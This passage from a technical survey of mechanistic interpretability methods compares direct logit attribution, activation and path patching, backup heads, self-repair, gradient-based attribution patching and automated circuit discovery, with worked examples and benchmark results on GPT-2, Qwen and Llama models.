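Inverting both signals makes the model prefer the repeated name almost as strongly as it had preferred the correct one. The source prompts in the last row have the two names' roles exchanged, so by symmetry they should give about −3.55. On that assumption, the four heads have a necessity of 6.71/7.10, or about 0.94. The effects of the two signals are nearly additive: the formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token differs from the measured values by less than 0.3 on average, where each signal is +1 when original and −1 when inverted, and the token signal is 0 when random.

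The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Swapping in their outputs from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Swapping in outputs from prompts that changed only which name was repeated had less than 8% of that effect.

Other work has found the same arrangement. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied path patching to a larger GPT-2 model. Patching to the logits identified mover heads, patching to the movers' queries identified three inhibition heads, and patching to the inhibition heads' values identified duplicate token and induction heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) found one of these links in GPT-2 small by splitting the weights into simpler parts. The parts that one S-inhibition head uses to write its output contribute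 most to the query of the negative name mover in layer 11.

*Detection Without Suppression*, a study of how models acquire this skill during training, used head ablation to compare S-inhibition heads with name movers. By the end of training, it measured the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the logit difference at 10.8 times that of the name movers. Some of that ratio may reflect backup name movers, which take over when the usual ones fail, but the ranking is the reverse of what attribution would suggest.

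*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned path patching into a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this version treats the network as an arbitrary graph and can test any number of paths at once.

### A low-ranked head in Qwen3-8B

The middle-layer head that Frank studied in Qwen3-8B shows a similar mismatch in a much larger model. It supplied less than 1% of the direct attribution and ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads. But its necessity of 1.13% and sufficiency of 0.34% had the highest product among the ten heads that Frank swapped. The sign-flip test gave the same result when Frank applied it to the highest product among all ten, to account for the possibility that the best of ten could score high by luck.

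The result shows that a head can rank low by attribution and still have a detectable effect. Attribution may have missed more important heads, because Frank chose the ten heads beforehand with a different intervention and never swapped the other 1,142. The later heads that Frank tested also contributed less than 1% each, so this head's low attribution is not unusual among them.

The effects are also small. A necessity of 1.13% is hardly larger than an attribution just under 1%, and the two percentages have different denominators. The attribution used the directions of particular tokens, while the swaps measured the likelihood of a fixed continuation, which may explain some of the mismatch in rank.

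### When attribution and swaps agree

Li and colleagues state the relation between the methods as an identity:

swap effect = attribution change + residual

The attribution change is the new activation's attribution minus the old one's, summed over the swapped components. The residual is the rest of the swap's effect on the output, including every change in later components outside the swapped set. Li and colleagues leave the division by σ out of their attributions, so their residual also includes the effects of normalisation.

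In the two-head example, replacing clean activations with corrupted ones gives:

| Swapped in the clean run | Attribution change | Residual | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| B | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| A and B | −4 | 0 | −4 |

Direct logit attribution predicts none of the effect of swapping A alone, but it predicts the full effect of swapping A together with B, which relays A's signal. Attribution can therefore accurately predict the effect of swapping a set of components even if it fails for some of them individually.

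If the average residual is between −ε and ε, the average swap effect lies within ε of the attribution change. Li and colleagues prove the same bound for their removal test. Scores are divided by the total effect, so they can be off by at most ε divided by that total. In their symbol-counting experiment, a residual of 0.1 logits could shift a score by 0.42 at the smallest total effect (0.239 logits), but by only 0.03 at the largest (3.184 logits).

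The identity holds for any model because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. It is useful only when the residual is small, and attribution cannot show whether it is. Only normalisation can cause a residual for components in the last MLP block, but nearly the whole model comes after a head in an early layer and can contribute to that head's residual.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on 500 sets of heads for each ordering of the symbols. Changes in attribution had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92 with the effects of zeroing the heads, and 0.76 to 0.88 with the effects of swaps. These figures support using attribution to decide what to test, but they don't bound its error, because the correlation could be perfect even if every swap effect were twice the change in attribution. All the interventions took place at the final position of the prompt, where heads write the answer.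 Agreement is likely to be worse for heads that act at earlier positions, because they have no attribution at those positions.

### Output that later layers erase

Attribution can also overstate a component's effect. Suppose one head writes +3 along the answer direction, and a second, later head reads that output and writes −3 along the same direction. Attribution gives the first head +3 and the second −3. But if a swap sets the first head's output to zero, the second head writes zero too, and the logit difference stays the same. In the identity, the attribution change is −3, the residual is +3 and the swap effect is 0.

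Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in a small four-layer transformer. They tracked how much of a head's output *b* remained in the later residual stream *a*, using the ratio (*a* · *b*)/(*b* · *b*). A ratio of 1 means the output is fully present, and 0 means nothing remains along its direction. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed at about 1 through the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block.

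Six of the eight heads in that attention block wrote in the opposite direction to the early head, together cancelling a median of 91% of its output. To test whether this erasure depended on the early head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input to the six heads' value vectors and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the early head's output.

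This erasure distorts direct logit attribution, which scores the early head's output and its cancellation separately. Janiak and colleagues compared the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 passages. The attribution of the early head had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the erasing heads' response to it. Each extra logit attributed to the early head came with about −0.61 logits attributed to that response.

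Janiak and colleagues also wrote prompts on which the early head seemed to help choose the answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head had a sizeable attribution for "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input with unrelated text, using 300 random samples. The attribution barely changed, so the head could not have been using anything in the sentence to favour "bottom". When they did the same to other heads with high attributions, those attributions changed a great deal.

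The early head's output can still affect the logits indirectly, since components in between can use it before the later heads remove it. Attribution doesn't measure indirect effects either. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and leave open how common erasure is elsewhere.

Averaging direct logit attributions over prompts with different correct answers corrects for heads that always favour one answer. A head that always favours "bottom" over "top" gets a positive score when "bottom" is correct and a negative one when "top" is, so the two cancel. Averaging doesn't help find a head that acts only through later heads, because its attribution is zero on every prompt. Interchange interventions can detect such a head, which is a reason to run them alongside attribution.

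### Using attribution as a screen

Because direct logit attribution needs no extra run for each component, researchers often use it to choose which components to swap. Gradient-based methods can estimate the effects of the swaps with a similar amount of compute, but these estimates also have errors.

A shortlist made this way leaves out the heads that attribution misses. Li and colleagues took theirs from the sensitivity ranking. They prove that enough independent pairs of prompts will recover the correct shortlist, meaning the heads with the largest attribution changes in the long run, provided there is a clear gap in attribution between the last head included and the first one left out. A head like A in the two-head example would be missing from that list however many prompts they used.

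Direct logit attribution is better suited to measuring what late heads write. Jiao and colleagues studied how one wrong example among several correct ones misleads a model about a rule. The wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average across their four models and two tasks, and by up to 58 points. The researchers expected late heads to produce the wrong choice, so they compared each head's attribution with and without the wrong example. They selected the heads whose support for the correct rule over the wrong one fell most, which were concentrated in later layers.

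For the earlier stage, they instead looked for heads that attend unusually strongly to an example at a particular position and whose output changes sharply when that example is wrong. These heads were mostly in early to middle layers. Disabling a small number of them improved performance by more than 10%. It also significantly reduced how much the late heads favoured the wrong rule, so part of the effect that attribution had measured in the late heads came from earlier heads that were selected without attribution.

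## Redundant and interacting components

A swap can find a head that acts only through later heads, but it can miss a component if another would produce the same effect without it. Swapping the first component then barely changes the output, even though that component produced the output in the ordinary run. Philosophers of causation have studied this problem at length.

### Two rocks and one bottle

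Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, so someone using a simple removal test would conclude that her throw was not a cause. Philosophers call this pattern preemption. In overdetermination, both rocks arrive together, and either alone would have broken the bottle.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern's definition of an "actual cause" handles preemption by holding some facts at the values they really had. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) lists three conditions:

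- The cause and the effect both happened.
- With some set of other variables held at their actual values, removing the cause would remove the effect.
- No part of the proposed cause is superfluous.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw fails the test whatever we hold fixed, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle with or without his throw.

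| Test | Suzy's rock arrives first | Both rocks arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Suzy's throw | Breaks | Breaks |
| Remove Billy's throw | Breaks | Breaks |
| Remove Suzy's throw, hold what Billy's rock did | Survives | Breaks |
| Remove both throws | Survives | Survives |

Removing one throw at a time gives the same results whether Billy's rock is preempted or both rocks arrive together. Holding fixed whether Billy's rock hit helps only with preemption. When the rocks arrive together, Billy's rock does hit, so with that held fixed, the bottle still breaks without the other throw.

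### Backup heads in GPT-2

Language models also contain redundant components. After finding the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with averages, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the altered model, found other heads that now affected the logits directly, and named the eight strongest "backup name movers". On ordinary prompts, four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two copy both names equally, one copies the first occurrence of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subject of each clause.

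A faithfulness test doesn't reveal that a circuit is missing the backup and negative name movers. A smaller circuit without them came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. The smaller circuit failed a second test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from both it and the model, because only the model had backups. The 26-head circuit passed that test but failed a harder one, in which a greedy search chose heads to remove to maximize the gap between the circuit's and the model's logit differences. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

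Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, later measured how the backups take over when the name movers are ablated. On their prompts, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their usual outputs after this ablation lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component on activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no ranking based on those three measurements can separate the two.

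One way to find backup heads is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The method needs two runs per candidate head on each prompt, plus two shared runs, but researchers must already know which components to remove before testing the candidates.

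The word "backup" also covers heads that do different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that three of the four backups resembling name movers have about the same swap effect whether or not the name movers are ablated, so these three work in parallel with the name movers all the time. Head 2 in layer 10 is closer to a true reserve, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. Head 2 in layer 11 normally lowers the logit difference by 0.36, but raises it by 0.24 when the name movers are ablated.

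### Self-repair beyond one task

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

McGrath and colleagues gave a language model factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output on 15 other prompts. For each layer, they compared the resulting fall in the top answer's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit. The fall was smaller than the direct contribution for most prompts and layers, although they had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, when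 they replaced the output of layer 18, the direct contribution of layer 20 rose substantially, and late MLP blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. They call this compensation the "Hydra effect" but acknowledge that the name overstates the result, because the repair is only partial on average.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

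Some of this repair involves no backup at all. Ablating a head usually shrinks the final residual stream, and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. For a head with only the final normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation offsets more than half of the 0.51 loss. The same formula applies to a logit difference, which is usually much smaller than a single logit. With a difference of 3.56, the first term falls from 0.30 to 0.07, so this kind of repair should be smaller in studies that use the logit difference.

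Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from a small, changing set of MLP neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and stop doing so when that output disappears. Normalisation matters less in GPT-2's name circuit, where the known backups still grew about 80% as much when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed.

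Evidence for backups in other circuits is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their growth ranking with measured repair in 12 tests on four kinds of head. The two agreed in direction in 11 tests, but their rank correlation averaged only 0.12.

### What a circuit can leave out

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that these are general weaknesses of counterfactual tests. The first problem is overdetermination. Suppose two neurons feed a third whose activation levels off at 1. The third neuron's activation is 0.9999 when both are on, 0.953 when one is on, and 0.047 when neither is on. Starting with both on, swapping either one changes the third neuron's activation by about 0.05, and swapping both changes it by 0.95. A search that tests neurons one at a time and discards effects below 0.1 would therefore drop both.

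Mueller considers preemption easier to uncover because an ordinary ablation finds the first component, and removing it then exposes the second. This works only if the second component doesn't fully compensate for the loss of the first. If it did, a one-at-a-time search would miss both, because removing either one alone would leave the output unchanged.

The second problem is that causal dependence doesn't always carry through a chain. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it.

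Swapping component A may change component B, and swapping B may change the model's answer, even though swapping A does not change the answer. If B affects the answer, A is sure to affect it too when A can set B to any of its values and every path from A to the answer passes through B. Few heads or neurons meet these conditions, because many components feed into each one and the residual stream carries information around it. An arrow in a circuit diagram therefore supports a claim only about the two components it joins, and a claim about the whole chain must be tested separately. Path patching, as Wang and colleagues used it, partly tests the whole chain because it measures each link by its effect on the logits.

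Keeping only components that affect the answer can also leave out earlier components that feed into them. An earlier study of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists found a layer 3 feature that moves to the next number, but no features feeding into it. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on that feature instead of on the answer. The new circuit included layer 0 features for particular numbers, layer 1 features for sequences of numbers, and layer 2 features for increasing sequences. It also included features for citations, which were common in the dataset. Measuring effects on an intermediate feature explains more of the computation but also picks up irrelevant features, so Mueller recommends more varied data and separate test sets.

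Mueller argues that missing even a few components of a circuit could matter, because a model may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, which would make the omissions systematic. Researchers also usually apply a cutoff that turns graded effects into a yes or no. This weakens the objection that a redundant component should still show a small effect because effects in neural networks are graded.

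The case for overdetermination was partly theoretical in 2024. Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of components pushing in the same direction usually add up, so each component can be detected.

### Searching in both directions

Mueller recommends inserting activations as well as removing them, because a component that is unnecessary may still be sufficient. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a search method. They show that noising and denoising together recover every input to the AND, OR and additive (ADDER) gates described earlier, although neither does so alone.

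When either of two inputs is enough to produce the output (an OR gate), a greedy noising search discards the first input it tests, because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. A search that estimates each input's effect from gradients drops both.

The combined method sums the circuit's mismatch with the model on clean prompts and its mismatch on corrupted prompts, then looks for the circuit of a given size with the lowest total. Chen and colleagues built this into three existing search methods and ran them on GPT-2 small for three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. Repeated searches from different random seeds also produced more similar circuits. On indirect object identification with 5,000 connections, the average number of differences between two circuits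 fell by 127 for a greedy search and by about 510 for a method that learns which connections to keep.

Combined circuits were no more faithful than noising circuits, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show a practical advantage. One use is comparing tasks. If two tasks make conflicting demands on a connection, but one task uses it only as one of several OR inputs, the model can perform that task without it. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore translate circuits into logical formulas before counting conflicts, instead of just counting shared parts.

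Preemption and overdetermination produce the same pattern of single-swap scores in both directions, so an OR label could indicate either one. The guarantees also apply only when a gate feeds the output directly. Suppose the answer requires A3 and at least one of A1 and A2. Corrupting A1 in the clean run changes nothing because A2 still works, and restoring A1 in the corrupted run changes nothing because A3 is still missing, so A1 scores zero in both directions.

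### Holding later heads in place

Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), apply Halpern's idea to swaps. They call the components held fixed "witnesses". After swapping a set of heads, they pin some later heads to the activations they had on the prompt the model is running on, so those heads can't compensate. For noising:

effect = m(clean) − m(clean, with the set from corrupted and the witnesses from clean)

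In GPT-2 small, the effect averaged over choices of witnesses was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for their backups. The ordinary noising effects were 0.14 and 0.74, which makes the backups look like the main mechanism.

Researchers seldom know which heads to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many random choices of both the swapped set and the witnesses (the pinned heads). They call the result the witness-integrated set effect. The averaging idea comes from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), which proves that under certain conditions its own score is never zero for an actual cause in Halpern's sense. The theorem doesn't show that everything with a positive score is a cause.

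One way to score a single head is to compare sets of heads of equal size, subtracting the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it. In a hypothetical model that illustrates how pinning changes the result, a primary head adds 2 to the output, a backup head adds 2 only if the primary is missing, and a third head does nothing. On the corrupted prompt, none of the three heads adds anything.

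| Heads swapped | Drop, backup free to respond | Drop, backup pinned unless swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Primary and backup | 2 | 2 |
| Primary and idle head | 0 | 2 |
| Backup and idle head | 0 | 0 |

Without pinning, the primary and the backup each score 1 − 0 = 1, and the idle head scores 0 − 2 = −2. With pinning, the primary scores 2 − 0 = 2, while the backup and the idle head each score 1 − 2 = −1. Swapping sets without pinning finds every head that must be swapped out to stop the behaviour. Pinning finds the head that produced the answer on this run and gives an unused backup the same score as an idle head. Because a head with no role can score below zero, only the ranking is meaningful.

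### Learning which sets to swap

Testing every set is impossible in practice. GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible trios of heads, against 144 single heads, and the number of sets of any size is 2¹⁴⁴. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore train a search procedure, JuntaLearner, to find sets worth testing:

1. Give every head an adjustable number that determines how likely the search is to select it.
2. Add random noise to these numbers and select the *k* heads with the highest totals.
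3. Swap all the selected heads on a batch of prompt pairs, pin any witnesses, and measure the drop in the logit difference.
4. Adjust the numbers so that sets causing larger drops become more likely. Selection is all-or-nothing, so a smooth approximation supplies the gradients.
5. Repeat, reducing *k* in stages. For Llama-3.1-8B the stages were 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7 heads.

Large sets of heads can reveal joint effects, and smaller sets help separate the effects of individual heads. The final ranking is based on the sum of each head's gradients over the whole run, with a cap on how much any one step can contribute.

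Three measures score the ranking by its top heads. "Kill" is the necessity of the circuit, relative to swapping every head. "Net" is the task-specificity score described earlier, which subtracts the average harm to other tasks. It caps the target score at 1 and counts any improvement on another task as zero harm, so neither excess damage nor a side benefit can raise the result. The third is faithfulness. Each final score averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 1 head to 2 counts as much as the step from 10 to 20.

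The experiments covered GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, repeated sequences, and tracking which object is in which box.

| Ranking method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
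| Exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Best gradient estimate of single-head effects | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, trained for faithfulness | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely beat exact noising of single heads on average. The scores in the tuned row are biased upward because each is the best of 24 to 76 configurations for that task and model. On GPT-2 small, where the backups are best documented, the two methods scored within a few hundredths of each other on nearly every task. JuntaLearner's advantage was clearest on Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat every baseline on all three measures.

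Training on shrinking sets gave higher predicted scores than training on single heads for every model and measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider this the clearest sign that sets matter. Each of the nine differences was smaller than one standard deviation of its estimate, so the evidence is that all nine were in the same direction.

Witness pinning contributed little to these results. None of the three default settings uses it, and pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores, and the most specific circuits for all five tasks came from runs with pinning. The scores were probably poor partly because the tests leave every other head free to respond. A circuit must include the backups to do well on removal, and pinning makes the search less likely to select them.

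JuntaLearner is faster than exact noising only on large models. Exact noising needs a run for every head on every prompt pair, while JuntaLearner needs a fixed amount of training. On the slowest Llama task, training took 14 to 16 minutes and exact noising took 97. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

### A model that never runs

Pinning puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. If the name movers failed, the backups would respond, but pinning stops them. Ordinary swaps also create artificial states, and path patching already holds other heads fixed. The pinned values are at least real activations from the base prompt, while mean ablation uses averages that, as *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* points out, no input produces.

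However, pinning can create effects that would not occur without it. In the earlier example, one head adds 3 to the answer's logit and a later head cancels it, so removing the first head changes nothing. If we pin the second head at −3, removing the first appears to lower the answer's logit by 3.

Pinning too many heads also hides indirect effects, which swaps were meant to capture. If every later head outside the swapped set stays at its clean activation, the swap can affect the logits only directly or through MLP blocks, as in path patching to the final residual stream. An S-inhibition head would then score close to zero, because it works by redirecting the name movers. Averaging over partial sets of witnesses leaves some routes through later heads open, but the score then depends on how many heads each draw pins.

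Whether the objection matters depends on how the score is used. If the score is meant to explain how GPT-2 small produced "Mary" on an ordinary run, holding the backups inactive is reasonable because they were inactive on that run. The ordinary effect of 0.14 is the relevant figure for predicting what happens when someone disables the name movers, because the backups will be free to respond.

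## Searching a whole model for a circuit

An exact search for a circuit needs one run of the model per component for every pair of prompts. That is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for neurons. Pythia-1B, a small open model, has 131,072 neurons across its 16 layers. Swapping each one at a single token position over 400 pairs would take about 52 million runs. Components also interact, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that accounting for this fully would take a run for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of *n* components. Researchers therefore estimate the components' effects first, then run real swaps only on those that score well.

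### The gradient shortcut

Consider one activation on the base prompt, with value *a*, and the value *a′* it has on the source. In a swap, everything before the component stays the same and everything after it responds, so the output measure *m* depends only on the value we put in. The exact effect is *m*(*a′*) − *m*(*a*). If *m* were a straight line, this would equal the distance moved multiplied by the slope:

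estimated swap effect = (*a′* − *a*) × slope of *m* at *a*

If the activation is a vector, each entry has its own slope, and the estimate is the sum of the products.

*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) introduced this estimate under that name. It is fast because a single backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust a model's weights, gives the slope for every activation at once. Each pair of prompts needs only one run on the source, one on the base and one backward pass, however many components there are. In GPT-2 XL, swapping each of 1,200 heads at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs, which makes it 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first swap each head at all positions together, then test positions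 separately only for the important heads.

Unlike direct logit attribution, attribution patching includes indirect effects, because it computes the slope with a backward pass through all the later components.

The estimate can be inaccurate because it assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. The table compares estimates for two curved functions. One squares the activation, and the other is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends.

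| Estimate | *m* = *a*², *a* from 1 to 3 | *m* = 4/(1 + e^−*a*), *a* from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Real swap | 8 | 3.86 |
| Slope at the base value | 4 | 0.57 |
| The same, corrected for curvature | 8 | 2.74 |
| Average slope at five points along the way | 8 | 3.87 |

The base value lies on an almost flat part of the S-curve, so the gradient misses about 85% of the effect. Similarly, when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query hardly alters the weights, but a full swap may move the attention elsewhere. *AtP* (2024) identifies this as one reason that attribution patching overlooks important components, and addresses it by recalculating the attention weights exactly whenever a query or key changes. The other reason it gives is cancellation. If a component has large positive and negative effects that nearly offset each other, a modest error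 in either can make the estimate close to zero. Randomly dropping parts of the backward pass helps expose such components.

Nanda compared estimates with real swaps on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block. Swapping the whole stream is a large change, and because of normalisation, the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the stream.

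In a search, overlooking a component is worse than overrating one, because only shortlisted components are tested with real swaps. *AtP* therefore recommends also swapping random groups of the low-scoring components, to put a statistical limit on how large any missed effect could be.

### Repairing the estimate

The simplest correction is to measure the curvature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. For a single number, this term is half the squared distance times the rate at which the slope changes. For the square function, it is ½ × 2² × 2 = 4, exactly the missing amount. Computing it takes one more backward pass. For longer moves, they divide the distance into several steps and correct each one.

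They measured errors on the five components with the largest true effects in each task, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient | One correction | Five-step correction | Average slope, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
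| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | – |

In Pythia-410M, the swap moved activations so far that a single correction overshot and doubled the error. On factual prompts, even the five-step correction left an error of nearly half the range, so the ranking is not very reliable for studying factual recall this way.

The curvature comes mainly from later layers. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and that of the whole path to the output. Correcting only for the neuron's own curvature raised the error above 750%.

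Such errors can change which heads a researcher examines. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, an early member of the indirect object circuit, ranked 7th by real swaps but 27th by gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the correction to the original estimate as a warning sign. For this head the ratio was 1.32, far above their cutoff of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half exceeded that cutoff, but only 36% of the estimates above the cutoff were that bad.

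*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that a few components account for most of the error in attribution patching, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. Running the actual swap for a small, well-chosen set of components removes much of the error, and the measured errors can then be used to adjust the remaining estimates.

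Integrated gradients, a technique from 2017, replaces the slope at the base value with the average slope along the path from *a* to *a′*. On the S-curve, averaging over five points brings the estimate within 0.02 of the true effect. Doing this separately for every head is slow. Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 days per task on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B. A much faster version moves the input embeddings step by step from source to base and takes the slopes of all components at each step. All components then change together, so the result no longer estimates the effect of one swap with everything else left alone. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, recommends integrated gradients applied to connections as its default method.

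Relevance patching changes the backward pass instead. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats the attention weights, the normalisation factor and the gate inside each neuron's activation function as constants, fixed at their values on the base prompt. In GELU, a common activation function, the output is *x* times a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on *x*. Moving *x* from −1 to 1 raises the output by 1. The ordinary slope at −1 is slightly negative and gives an estimate of −0.17. Holding the gate at 0.16, its value at −1, gives an estimate of +0.32, which is too small but has the right sign.

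Relevance patching takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching. Over 100 indirect object prompts, its estimates for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of real swaps, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. But because it fixes the attention weights, it misses any effect that works by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers this way, so a search that relies only on relevance patching could underrate such heads.

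### From scores to circuits

Researchers turned rankings of components into circuits by hand until 2023, when Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this step in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with every connection in the model and works backwards from the output, giving each connection its corrupted value in turn. If this changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, the connection stays corrupted for the rest of the search.

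Given prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which call for a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But ACDC needs a run for every connection, and its results can depend on the order in which it tests them. Like any greedy search, it can also discard one of two inputs when either is enough.

Matryoshka attribution, from Arora and colleagues, learns a ranking by corrupting many components at once. Each component has an adjustable score, which starts at zero. Training repeats these steps:

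1. Choose a random pair of prompts and a random circuit size *k*.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to *k*, by adding the same constant to every score and applying an S-shaped function.
3. Run the model on the base. Each component's output is a mixture of its own value and its source value, in proportion to its weight.
4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the base answer more strongly.

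With three components scored 2, 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for *k* = 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for *k* = 2. A larger *k* raises every weight, so the circuits nest, which is why the method is named after nesting dolls. One training run therefore ranks the components for circuits of every size. Arora and colleagues prove that a single training step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. With further training, the scores can also reflect how components behave when others are corrupted too, much as in the learned search over sets of heads.

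### How the benchmark scores circuits

Until 2025, most papers tested search methods on their own tasks with their own measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare these methods on the same prompts. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

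Each method ranks the model's components or connections. The benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures the faithfulness of each one. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve with two summary scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better.

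If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 over half the range of sizes and 0.5 over the other half, its CPR is 1 and its CMD is 0.5. A method whose circuits match the model at every size also has a CPR of 1, but its CMD is 0. Mueller and colleagues suggest CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that work against the answer.

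They also trained a model to identify indirect objects using a known circuit, which let them check directly how often a method ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method, applied to connections | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Ranking of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real swaps, one at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
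| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
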